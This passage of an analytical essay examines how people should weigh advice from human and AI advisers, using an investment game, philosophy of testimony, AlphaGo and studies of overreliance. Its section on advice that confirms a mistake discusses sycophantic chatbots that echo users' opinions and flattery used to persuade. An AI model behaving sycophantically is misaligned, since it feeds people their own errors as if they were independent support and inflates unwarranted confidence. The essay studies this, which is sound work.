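The rule also works for an investor who doesn't know *q*. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be good, with a reliability of 0.9, or useless, with a reliability of 0.5. For a single recommendation, only the average reliability of 0.7 matters. A recommendation to invest then raises the chance of a return from 30% to 50%. Investing $10 would pay $7.50 on average, so the investor should keep the money.

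The advice also changes the investor's opinion of the adviser. A good adviser would say "invest" to about 34% of investors like this one, and a useless one would say it to about 50%. Hearing "invest" therefore lowers the investor's estimate of the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to about 40%.

Another investor starts out 95% sure that the adviser is good. The average reliability is now 0.88, and the same advice raises the chance of a return from 30% to about 76%, so this investor should hand over the money. Both investors have read the history in the same way and reasoned correctly. An observer therefore can't conclude that this investor trusts the adviser too much just because they follow the advice, and would have to ask why the investor was 95% sure to begin with.

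Experience with the adviser could settle the disagreement. The investor who began 50% sure that the adviser was the good one would need to be about 81% sure before following "invest" in a case like this. Three correct recommendations in a row would be enough to reach that level. Schreck and colleagues' players see only one recommendation, so they have to rely on what they already believed.

Philosophers disagree about what a person may believe in that position. In *Experts*, an article on how laypeople can choose between specialists, Goldman (2001) describes a view held by Tyler Burge and Richard Foley that a speaker's bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to accept it, even without evidence that the speaker is reliable. Both versions of this view still leave room for keeping one's own judgement. In Burge's version, stronger reasons on the other side cancel the entitlement to accept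 the assertion, and Foley holds that people who disagree with someone have more reason, at first, to trust themselves.

Goldman leaves the general question open but argues that, whatever the answer, what a hearer learns about the speaker matters a great deal. If you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed and someone nearby describes the passing traffic, it seems reasonable to believe them. It no longer seems reasonable if you open your eyes and see that they are wearing a blindfold.

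### Strange advice as evidence against the adviser

The more surprising the advice, the more it counts against the adviser. If the chance of a return before the advice were 1% instead of 30%, the advice to invest would reduce the chance that the adviser is the good one from 50% to about 18%, and the chance of a return would rise only to 2.3%. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, gives the example of a doctor whose advice has always been sensible, but who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating her as a medical authority.

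David Hume made the classic argument of this kind in 1748, in an essay on miracles. If someone told him they had seen a dead man restored to life, he would ask whether it was less likely that the event had happened or that the person was lying or mistaken, and he would "always reject the greater miracle".

Hume's comparison is exact when the adviser is equally reliable for both answers. The advice "invest" then makes a return more likely than not only if the initial chance of a return was greater than the adviser's chance of being wrong. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, the initial chance must exceed 1%. A risk-neutral investor should act on the advice only if the initial chance exceeds about 2%, because the game requires odds of 2 to 1 in favor of a return.

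The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on miracles gives a similar formula as one reading of Hume, but scholars dispute that reading. Peter Millican thinks Hume meant the typical rate of falsehood for a whole type of testimony. The article replies, drawing on the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, that a single witness may be more believable on some subjects and in some circumstances than in others, so an average over everything they say is of little help. Likewise, *q* has to be the adviser's reliability on this kind of recipient.

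Hume also claimed that no testimony had ever been good enough to establish a miracle, and many readers have taken him to mean that none could be. Earman argues in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* that Bayes' rule clarifies the structure of Hume's argument but doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Charles Babbage pointed out in 1837 that enough independent witnesses can outweigh any improbability, provided they tell the truth more often than not. For example, if a recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning half, and four independent advisers, each with a reliability of 0.9, all say "invest", the chance rises to 87%.

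When one adviser makes many improbable claims, there is more reason to distrust that adviser. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses Henry, who tells many unlikely stories. Each story is evidence for only one event, but all of them are evidence that Henry is a liar. Similarly, if an unknown adviser says "invest" about five different recipients who each have a 30% chance of returning half, the chance that it is the good adviser falls from 50% to about 13%, before the investor has seen any results. A single such recommendation would lower that chance much less.

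### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Babbage's argument works only if the witnesses are independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, learning that a thousand followers agree adds nothing. More generally, Goldman shows that a second opinion is worthless as additional evidence if

Pr(second agrees | first asserts it and it is true) = Pr(second agrees | first asserts it and it is false)

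The second person only has to be equally likely to copy the first whether the first is right or wrong. They don't have to copy the first every time.

Suppose two advisers with a reliability of 0.8 both say "invest" about a recipient with a 30% chance of returning half. If they judge independently, the chance of a return rises to 87%. If the second always copies the first, it rises only to 63%, the same as with one adviser. If the second copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, it rises to 72%, just enough to invest. Someone who asks two chatbots built from much the same data may be in the half-copying case or close to the always-copying one, and usually can't tell which.

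Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general, because Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is at least hard to apply when people don't know how good the guru is. If the guru's followers chose him carefully, their number is some evidence that he is worth believing.

The investor and the adviser may also rely on the same evidence. Schreck and colleagues' adviser bases its recommendation on the recipient's past decisions. Suppose it recommends investing whenever the recipient returned half in the latest round. An investor who has studied the same history and correctly concluded that the chance of a return is 30% learns nothing from this advice, so the chance stays at 30% even if the adviser is right about 90% of recipients overall.

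The advice can still help an investor who has misread the history. But the rule for multiplying odds no longer applies, because the investor's estimate and the recommendation are now two interpretations of the same few decisions. The investor has to judge which interpretation is better.

Shared mistakes have a less obvious effect. Consider again 100 recipients of whom 30 would return half, an investor who expects all of them to keep the money, and an adviser who is right about 80. The adviser's 20 mistakes can fall in different places:

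| | Adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the investor's | Adviser tends to make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| "Invest", and the recipient would return half | 24 | 15 |
| "Invest", and the recipient would keep everything | 14 | 5 |
| Chance that "invest" is right | 63% | 75% |
| Chance that "keep" is right | 90% | 81% |

In the right-hand column, the adviser misses half of the generous recipients, just as the investor misses all of them. Agreement between the two is therefore less reassuring. But the adviser is now rarely wrong where the investor is right, so when it does contradict the investor, it deserves more attention. The investor should follow "invest" in the right-hand column and ignore it in the other, although the adviser is equally accurate overall. (Its reliability is no longer the same for both answers, so the simple rule with a single *q* doesn't cover this case.)

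### How a novice can assess an expert

None of these calculations helps an investor who has no idea what *q* might be. Goldman's article is about where such an idea could come from. His novice faces two experts who disagree, and has no confident opinion on the subject. He lists five kinds of evidence that could justify trusting one expert more than the other:

- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
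- assessments of the experts by third parties, including qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past results

The experts' arguments can help a novice decide whom to trust, even if the novice can't follow them. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to speed and polish, because practised debaters and coached witnesses can have both without knowing the subject. That warning applies more strongly to language models, which write fluently even about subjects they get wrong.

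On interests, he cites a 1999 study of cancer drug research, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks past results may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check them because questions that only experts can answer today may become easy to answer later. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. A novice can infer that someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something about the subject.

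Players in the investment game have almost none of this beyond the label "expert" or "AI". Unlike Goldman's novice, they also have an opinion of their own. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between assessing the issue and assessing the people who testify about it. It notes that Goldman and his successors prefer assessing the people, because experts' training gives them a large advantage on the issue. That reason is weaker in the game, because nobody has shown the players that their adviser has this advantage.

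### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the investor has good reason to think the adviser is more reliable than they are. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that when I have carefully judged that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out myself, that person's belief should replace my other reasons rather than be added to them. She calls this pre-emption. It differs from Bayes' rule, under which the investor would combine the advice with their own reading of the history. Zagzebski allows that even a satellite navigation system can have this kind of authority, although trust between people adds something that such a system lacks.

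Her argument, which comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is about past results. If I always follow an adviser who is right more often than I am, I will be right as often as the adviser. If I sometimes overrule the adviser for my own reasons, I will do worse. The person with 100 disagreements, for example, lost right answers by following the advice only 90% of the time.

But that person couldn't tell which advice was wrong. Someone who knew the adviser was weak on sport could do better by not always following the advice. So the argument shows only that people should not overrule a better adviser at random, and Zagzebski needs a stronger conclusion than that.

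In the investment game, pre-emption can improve an investor's beliefs and still lose them money. Suppose an adviser has a reliability of 0.8 and makes mistakes unrelated to the investor's, and 30 of 100 recipients would return half. An investor who expects every recipient to keep the money is right about 70 of them, while one who adopts the adviser's predictions is right about 80. If the second investor also acts on those beliefs, they invest in 38 recipients and end up with $9.80 on average, compared with $10 for someone who never invests. An investor who weighs the advice together with the history also concludes that each of the 38 will probably return half, but puts the chance at 63%, which is too low for a good bet, and so doesn't invest.

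The result is different if the adviser has already taken the history into account. Suppose records show that when the adviser says "invest" about recipients with this same history, 80 in 100 of them return half. The investor should then use 80% instead of their own estimate of 30%, because combining the two would count the history twice. Whether the investor should replace their own reasons with the advice or weigh the two together therefore depends on whether the adviser's figure already includes those reasons.

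Critics of pre-emption, the view that an authority's advice should replace a layperson's own reasons, point to cases where the adviser hasn't considered those reasons. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated that he should fly one leg at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed. He had little reason to doubt that the instructor knew the route better, but the instructor may never have considered why he had chosen the higher altitude. Defenders of pre-emption reply that an authority will normally have taken the layperson's reasons into account. That is plausible for an experienced instructor on a familiar route, but less so for an AI system that has only what someone has typed into it.

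Zagzebski's account also makes the reason for believing an authority independent of what the authority says. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. Under Bayes' rule, however, what the authority says does matter. If a recipient has a 10% chance of returning half, following the advice to "invest" requires a far better adviser than following the advice to "keep" does. The doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills is a problem for Zagzebski's condition, unless outrageous advice ends the doctor's authority. Jäger reports a proposal by Thomas Grundmann that people who don't know the subject can recognise such a loss of authority when other authorities disagree, the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or the claim has clearly false consequences outside the field.

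Another objection to Zagzebski's view comes from Arnon Keren, who points out that a person who disagrees with an authority can suspend judgement and so avoid the risk of a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the authority can also declare the evidence inconclusive, and that one should then follow the authority in this too. But an AI adviser that can answer only "invest" or "keep" cannot say that the evidence is inconclusive. A person who follows it completely has to be as definite as it is, even when the evidence is close to even.

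*To preempt or not to preempt* concludes that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's belief nor always add that belief to their reasons. This also seems right for the investment game.

### Move 37 and the asthma patients

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished professional commentators, and some thought it was a mistake. The program estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play the move. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to regard the move as brilliant.

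Suppose the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones had been free to reject its moves. Following move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol would have been reasonable, even though it contradicted the judgement of almost every expert. The program had beaten a European champion 5–0 and had just won its first game against Lee. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, but a move that humans rarely play can still be likely to work.

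The fourth game shows that not every strange move deserves trust. After an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo misjudged the position, made several moves that the commentators correctly thought were bad, and lost. AlphaGo still had an excellent overall record, but it was much less reliable in that kind of position, and someone following its advice would not have known how much less.

In the other case, from medicine, researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk than others. Doctors found this absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective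 that they died less often than other patients.

The model's prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. Using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people, because it would have deprived patients with asthma of the treatment that made them low-risk. More data of the same kind would only have confirmed the pattern. For this decision, *q* has to be the probability of correctly identifying patients who would be safe without intensive care, and the record did not measure that.

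A doctor would therefore have been right to reject the model's advice despite its good record, while a Go player would have been wrong to reject move 37. Both pieces of advice were highly counterintuitive, so the degree of surprise doesn't distinguish between them. AlphaGo's record came from winning games, which was also the aim of the move. The model's record came from patients whose treatment the advice would have changed, and doctors knew how asthma affects the lungs, which the model did not take into account.

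### Advice that never changes a decision

These cases raise the most serious objection to using counterintuitive advice as an indicator, which is that advice in the game is worth something to investors only if it could change what they do. An investor who decides never to switch will end up with the same money whether the adviser is excellent, useless or absent.

If 30 of 100 recipients would return half, a risk-neutral investor without advice keeps the $10 each time. With an adviser whose reliability is 0.9, the investor invests in the 34 recipients the adviser recommends, of whom 27 return half, and ends up with $10.65 on average. The extra 65 cents comes entirely from the 34 switches. If every switch counts as overtrust, an investor who uses this adviser perfectly overtrusts it 34 times, and could avoid overtrust only if the advice never changed a decision. The ideal Bayesian decision-maker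 that Guo and colleagues use as their benchmark would make the same 34 switches.

The objection is valid against an indicator that covers all switches. But Schreck and colleagues limit their claim to the most counterintuitive advice, from an adviser without a track record. The calculation above assumed a reliability of 0.9, which no player has observed. Even that reliability would not justify a switch for a recipient with a 1% chance of returning half, because the required reliability is 0.995.

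A short game probably cannot produce situations that extreme. Suppose an investor initially considers every rate of return between 0% and 100% equally likely. If a recipient then keeps everything in five of six rounds, the chance of a return next time is 25%, and the investor should follow "invest" if the adviser's reliability exceeds about 0.86. If the recipient keeps everything in all six, the chance is still 12.5%, and the required reliability is about 0.93. That is a lot to expect of an unknown adviser, but an investor who is very confident in AI systems could believe that this one is reliable enough.

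The stronger defence of the indicator is that the adviser has only the same history as the player. If 12.5% is the best possible estimate of the chance of a return after six refusals, then no adviser limited to those six decisions can justify investing, whatever its overall accuracy. A player who follows the advice would have to believe that the history contains a pattern they have missed which raises that chance to more than two in three. Without a reason to think that this adviser has found such a pattern, the player should keep the money.

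## What a person's own judgement can show

To use Schreck and colleagues' indicator, researchers have to find out what a person would have decided without the advice. The indicator also assumes that the person's own judgement was worth keeping, which is sometimes false.

### Three ways to find out what someone would have decided

The most direct way to find out what people would have decided alone is to ask for an answer before showing the advice. Spillner and colleagues did this with half of their participants, who changed their answer in 34.7% of the cases where the AI's prediction differed from it. Across all participants, final decisions matched the predictions 73.3% of the time. If the two halves agreed with the AI about equally often, these figures imply that roughly 59% of first answers already matched the prediction, so about four fifths of the agreement would have happened without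 any advice.

However, asking for a first answer also made people accept wrong predictions more often. Their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times those of participants who saw the prediction immediately, so someone who would otherwise accept 40% of wrong predictions would accept about 51%. Schemmer and colleagues had feared the opposite, that people would stick to an answer once they had committed to it. The result also contradicts a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which answering first reduced overreliance. The direction of the effect may depend on the task, so researchers can't simply correct for it.

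A first answer also doesn't show how firmly a person holds it. A player who is certain and a player who is torn both write "keep". If the form has no "don't know" option, people without an opinion look as if they had one. This matters because *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people become less willing to admit ignorance when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. A forced first answer can make someone who had no view and adopted the adviser's look as if they had abandoned their own judgement.

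Asking people after a decision what their intuition had been doesn't affect the decision, but by then the advice may have changed what they remember. A player who followed the advice to invest and ended up with $15 may sincerely recall having wanted to invest all along. If the advice persuaded 35 players and 15 of them misremember this way, researchers will count only 20 as persuaded. A player who lost the money may instead remember their doubts as stronger than they were. Researchers can keep the outcome from affecting these memories by asking before they reveal it, but the advice may still have changed them.

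A control group, such as the one in Schreck and colleagues' design, has neither problem. But it can't identify the players who would have invested anyway, which matters most when opinion is divided. Suppose 40 of 100 players invest without advice, and 70 of 100 invest when advised to. Most players keep their money without advice, so under the majority yardstick all 70 count as following counterintuitive advice, although about 40 of them would have invested anyway. The error is much smaller when 95 of 100 players keep their money without advice.

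| Measure of own judgement | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before the advice | Identifies each person who switched | How the person would have behaved if nobody had asked first |
| Self-report afterwards | Doesn't affect the decision | Judgements that the person no longer remembers correctly |
| Majority answer of a control group | Advice affects neither the answers nor the memory of them | People who disagree with the majority |

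Researchers can combine these measures by randomly assigning players to answer before seeing the advice, to see the advice immediately or to receive no advice. They can then estimate how much asking for an early answer changes behaviour, and still identify individual switches in the group that answers first. This improves the measurement of people's judgement without improving the judgement itself.

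### When the intuitive answer is wrong

Some problems lead most people to the same mistake. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven problems of this type to study how people reason with an AI assistant. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short justification. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems.

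| | Chatbot gives the right answer | Chatbot gives the tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot after consulting it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Right answers, whether or not they consulted it | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People working alone answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. Compared with them, people with access to the chatbot did much better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning.

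Schreck and colleagues' indicator gives nearly the opposite of the result one would want here. The chatbot's right answers contradicted the usual intuition, so following them counts as a sign of overtrust. Its wrong answers matched that intuition, so following them doesn't count, even though participants lost accuracy by doing so.

The reversal isn't complete, because people working alone got nearly half of the answers right. For a participant who had already worked out that the ball costs 5 cents, "10 cents" was the counterintuitive advice. Shaw and Nave did not record answers before the advice, so nobody knows how many participants were in that position.

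Without the first answers, it is also hard to tell how often participants surrendered. Participants who consulted a wrong chatbot gave its answer about 80 times in 100. But people working alone got 54 in 100 wrong, and many of those mistakes were presumably the tempting answer. If the participants who consulted the chatbot were about as good at the problems as everyone else, the chatbot caused 26 or somewhat more of the 80 errors. Across their three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted a wrong chatbot as surrender. This includes anyone who thought hard about the problem, made the common mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed.

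Shaw and Nave also tested whether time pressure, payment and feedback affect how people use the chatbot's advice. In an experiment with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per problem made participants less accurate overall, but did not reliably change how well they distinguished right from wrong advice. In another, with 450 people, some participants earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% among the other participants, and they followed its right answers slightly more often. The same participants received both the payments and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped. Even with both, participants got only 45.5% of the problems right when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 81.0% when it was set to be right.

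The indicator can also mislead on questions less contrived than problems with a tempting wrong answer, because intuition fails on those too. Jones and colleagues tested their questions about science, logic and probability on 90 students, who were on average 64% confident and 47% accurate. On the hardest question, labelled "canoe", only 19% chose the right one of two answers. An adviser who gave the right answer would have contradicted about four students in five, and by the majority yardstick, everyone who followed this adviser would have shown overtrust.

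This trap is unlikely in the investment game when the recipient's history is extreme, since anyone can see that six refusals in a row make another one likely. The indicator is harder to defend when the history is mixed. An investor may think that a recipient who has just returned half three times in a row is "due" to keep everything, much as some gamblers expect red after a run of black. Advice to invest would then contradict the investor's confident but poor judgement.

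Researchers can check for this in the game by comparing what unadvised players earned with what they would have earned from the opposite choice. But that comparison requires knowing how recipients behaved, and the indicator was appealing because it didn't require this knowledge. No comparable check exists for a moral question or a career decision, so researchers would have to assume that people's unaided judgement is sound.

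### Why agreement looks like a test of the adviser

People also judge advisers against their own judgement. If I am sure of an answer, anyone who gives a different one is probably wrong, and I have some reason to trust them less next time. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, argue that people learn about advisers this way when nobody tells them who was right.

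The method has a sound basis. On yes-or-no questions, let *a* be the person's accuracy and *b* the adviser's. If their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

share of agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62% of questions with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and on 54% with one who is right 60% of the time. The better adviser agrees more often, so the person can rank the two without knowing any of the answers.

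The ranking reverses for someone who is wrong more often than right. A person who is right 30% of the time will agree with the 80% adviser on only 38% of questions and with the 60% adviser on 46%. On questions where intuition usually misleads, people who judge advisers by agreement will therefore prefer the worse one.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested how people learn about advisers. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, said which box contained more and how sure they were, then heard an adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback on individual answers. The advisers were recorded voices paired with photographs of people, so the results may not fully apply to AI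 systems.

In the first experiment, the advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants'. Participants without feedback were more influenced by accurate advisers than by inaccurate ones, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them and the group with feedback. Much as the formula suggests, participants could judge advisers by agreement instead of by the right answers.

In the second experiment, some advisers tended to share the participant's mistakes. Two of the four advisers agreed with the participant equally often when the participant was right, but behaved very differently when the participant was wrong. The last two columns of the table follow from these rates and the participants' 70% accuracy:

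| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Chance that the participant is right after agreement | Chance after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees 60% of the time | 79% | 17% | 92% | 38% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 80% of the time | 79% | 83% | 69% | 75% |

The more accurate adviser is very useful, because when it disagrees, the participant is probably wrong. The more agreeable adviser confirms five out of six of the participant's mistakes, and its agreement should make the participant slightly less confident.

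Without feedback, participants' ratings of trust rose with how often an adviser agreed with them and showed no effect of accuracy. Accurate advisers did influence their final answers slightly more, so participants were somewhat better at using the advice than at rating the advisers. With feedback, accuracy affected trust far more than agreement did, though agreement still raised trust somewhat.

The third experiment compared advisers who were each right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often, but differed in when they agreed. When the participant had given a right answer, the "bias-sharing" adviser agreed 80% of the time if the participant was confident and 60% if the participant was unsure. The "anti-bias" adviser did the opposite. The anti-bias adviser is more useful, because support matters most to someone in doubt.

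Pescetelli and Yeung analysed data from 48 participants. The 25 who received feedback trusted the anti-bias adviser most, and clearly more than the bias-sharing adviser (p = 0.004). The 23 without feedback trusted the bias-sharing adviser most. They trusted it clearly more than a neutral adviser, but the difference from the anti-bias adviser could be chance (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test). The name "bias-sharing" is a little misleading, since all three advisers were equally unlikely to endorse a wrong answer. The second experiment is therefore the better evidence that people trust advisers who confirm their mistakes.

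### Agreement on questions with no right answer

In the dot task, researchers can tell people who was right. *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* (Yang, 2026) studied decisions for which the experiments supplied no right answer. Across four experiments, 859 physical education teachers, coaches and students with teaching experience judged a hypothetical situation and then saw an AI recommendation that agreed or conflicted with their judgement. For instance, a teacher might consider a pupil fit to train while an AI system warns of an injury.

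In the first experiment, participants who saw a conflicting recommendation trusted the system 1.06 standard deviations less than those who saw an agreeing one. In the last experiment, giving a reason for the recommendation shrank this gap by more than three quarters.

The lower trust could be a sensible response to evidence that the system is unreliable, a reluctance to hear disagreement, or both. Yang doesn't call it a mistake, because the scenarios don't establish whose judgement was better. Yang doesn't treat the effect of giving reasons as an improvement either, because a reason can also make people keep trusting bad advice.

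This restraint is justified, because nobody can tell which teachers reacted too strongly without knowing how often they were right on their own. Surprising advice is evidence against an unfamiliar adviser, as in the investment game, but only for someone whose own judgement is better than chance. Suppose a teacher thinks that a new system is equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, one disagreement should lower the chance that the system is the 90% one to about 34%, while one agreement should raise it to about 60%. If the teacher is right only half the time, neither should change the estimate.

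People don't always prefer an adviser who recommends what they already favour. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement about the decision from agreement about the reasons. They first measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then presented eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who puts family first, the three advisers might reply as follows:

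- Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children. This matches both the decision and the reason that the person's values favour.
- Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later. This matches only the decision.
- Take the promotion, because the extra money is how you will care for your children. This matches only the reason.

When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the adviser who matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one who matched both their reasons and their decision about 32%, and the one who matched only their decision about 30%. This preference weakened when they considered using the same advisers for new tasks. They moved towards the adviser who matched both, though no adviser was a consistent favourite. They also became more cautious as the AI gained control. They chose no adviser 12% of the time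 when the task was consultation, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

Yang's participants trusted a system less when it disagreed with them, while Park and colleagues' participants often chose an adviser that disagreed. The two findings may be compatible, because the adviser that Park's participants favoured appealed to their own values when it recommended the opposite decision, and the drop in trust that Yang found nearly disappeared when the system gave a reason. But the experiments also measured different things, since choosing an adviser isn't the same as trusting its answer or acting on it.

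Park and colleagues also inferred the "favoured" decision from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do. This is a fourth way to estimate someone's own judgement, and it is imprecise because, as Park and colleagues point out, the same value can lead people to different actions. A parent who puts family first may have wanted the promotion from the start, for the same reason the adviser gave, and so would not have found the advice counterintuitive.

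### Advice that confirms a mistake

If a person never learns the right answers and judges advisers by how often they agree with her, an adviser who simply repeats her opinion will look better than a more accurate, independent one. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and the independent adviser is right 80% of the time. She will agree with the independent adviser on 62% of questions and with the one who repeats her opinion on all of them, even though the latter, like the followers of Goldman's guru, adds no information.

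Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. Park and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models can agree with users who are wrong, and that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A user who asks a sycophantic chatbot for a second opinion may therefore get their own opinion back and treat it as independent support.

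The indicator does not detect this kind of overtrust. For example, an investor might believe that a recipient has a 70% chance of returning half, when the true chance is 40%. A sycophantic adviser picks up on the investor's leaning and recommends investing. The investor, who considers the adviser almost infallible, hands over the $10 and gets back $6 on average. Because the advice agreed with the investor's own judgement, there was no switch for the indicator to register, even though the investor trusts an adviser that provides no information.

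Because the investor would have invested anyway, the advice did no harm in a game with a fixed stake and a single decision. Outside the game, however, people who feel surer may risk more money or stop looking for evidence that would have changed their minds. Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest that AI advice can increase confidence without good reason. In the first, participants with access to the chatbot were on average 77% confident in their answers, compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the experiment with payments and feedback, participants with access were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong.

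In the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. This doesn't prove that flattery persuaded people, since advisers may also compliment those who are already changing their minds. The finding also concerns only persuasion. Flattery can lead someone to drop their own answer, and a researcher who had recorded that answer would notice the switch, but would miss flattery that left a wrong answer in place.

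None of these experiments tested a chatbot that adapted its recommendation to the user's stated opinion. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the tempting wrong answer whatever the participant thought, and Pescetelli and Yeung's agreeable advisers appeared to be human. The case that people overtrust sycophantic chatbots therefore combines three findings: people who get no feedback trust advisers who agree with them, they often accept a chatbot's wrong answer when it matches a common intuition, and they feel more confident with a chatbot available. Each step is plausible, but the size of the combined effect is uncertain.

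Researchers can detect some of this overtrust by measuring confidence as well as decisions. Pescetelli and Yeung recorded how much participants' confidence changed after the advice, a measure that works whether the adviser agrees or disagrees with the participant. In the investment game, an investor might put the chance of a return at 70%, hear the advice to invest and raise the estimate to 90%. That increase would be right for an independent adviser with a reliability of about 0.8. But if the investor had said beforehand that the adviser would do no better than a coin toss, the estimate should not have changed. The investor trusted the adviser more than their own opinion of it justified, even though their decision stayed the same.

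## Overtrust as accepting advice without checking

Under a process definition, a person overtrusts an adviser by accepting its advice with less scrutiny than they should. For example, an investor who hands over $10 because an adviser said "invest", without looking at the recipient's history on the same screen, seems to trust the adviser too much. The same criticism applies whether or not the recipient returns half, and even if the investor would have invested anyway, as when a sycophantic adviser confirms what they already thought.

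### Philosophers, pilots and lawmakers

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust in which people rely on something without questioning whether it is reliable. People walking on firm ground usually think about other things, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes they examine the ground before each step. They still rely on the ground whenever they put their weight down, but they don't trust it in this sense. This kind of trust is a general disposition not to question, so it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt.

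Nguyen's definition of trust differs from Lee and See's because high expectations are not enough. An investor who thinks an adviser is right 90% of the time, but reconsiders that figure before every decision, doesn't trust the adviser in Nguyen's sense. The investor would trust the adviser if they had stopped thinking about its reliability, even if they would estimate it at only 70% when asked.

Nguyen argues that people with limited time and attention must often stop questioning things, so an unquestioning attitude can't be a mistake in itself. He does not define overtrust, but a definition also has to specify when people should ask questions. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that tells runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles. Runners may have no other way across, but the manual tells them to slow down and hold on to something. This advice is possible because runners have often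 hurt themselves badly on such structures, which is a kind of track record.

Researchers who study pilots and other operators of automatic systems use "complacency" for a similar failing, in which an operator monitors the automation too little and may miss its failures. In a typical experiment, participants perform several tasks in a flight simulator while automation handles one of them, and researchers record how often they look at the instruments for that task. Complacency in this sense is a behaviour, and it can exist before anything has gone wrong.

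Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". "Automatically" describes how someone relies on the system, while "over-relying" means relying on it too much, and the article doesn't define how much is too much. It also doesn't require overseers to check every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, for example by face, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

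These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Awareness alone may not change what overseers do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle plausible but false AI answers and found that general warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped them detect more errors in three kinds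 of task.

### What the definition makes possible

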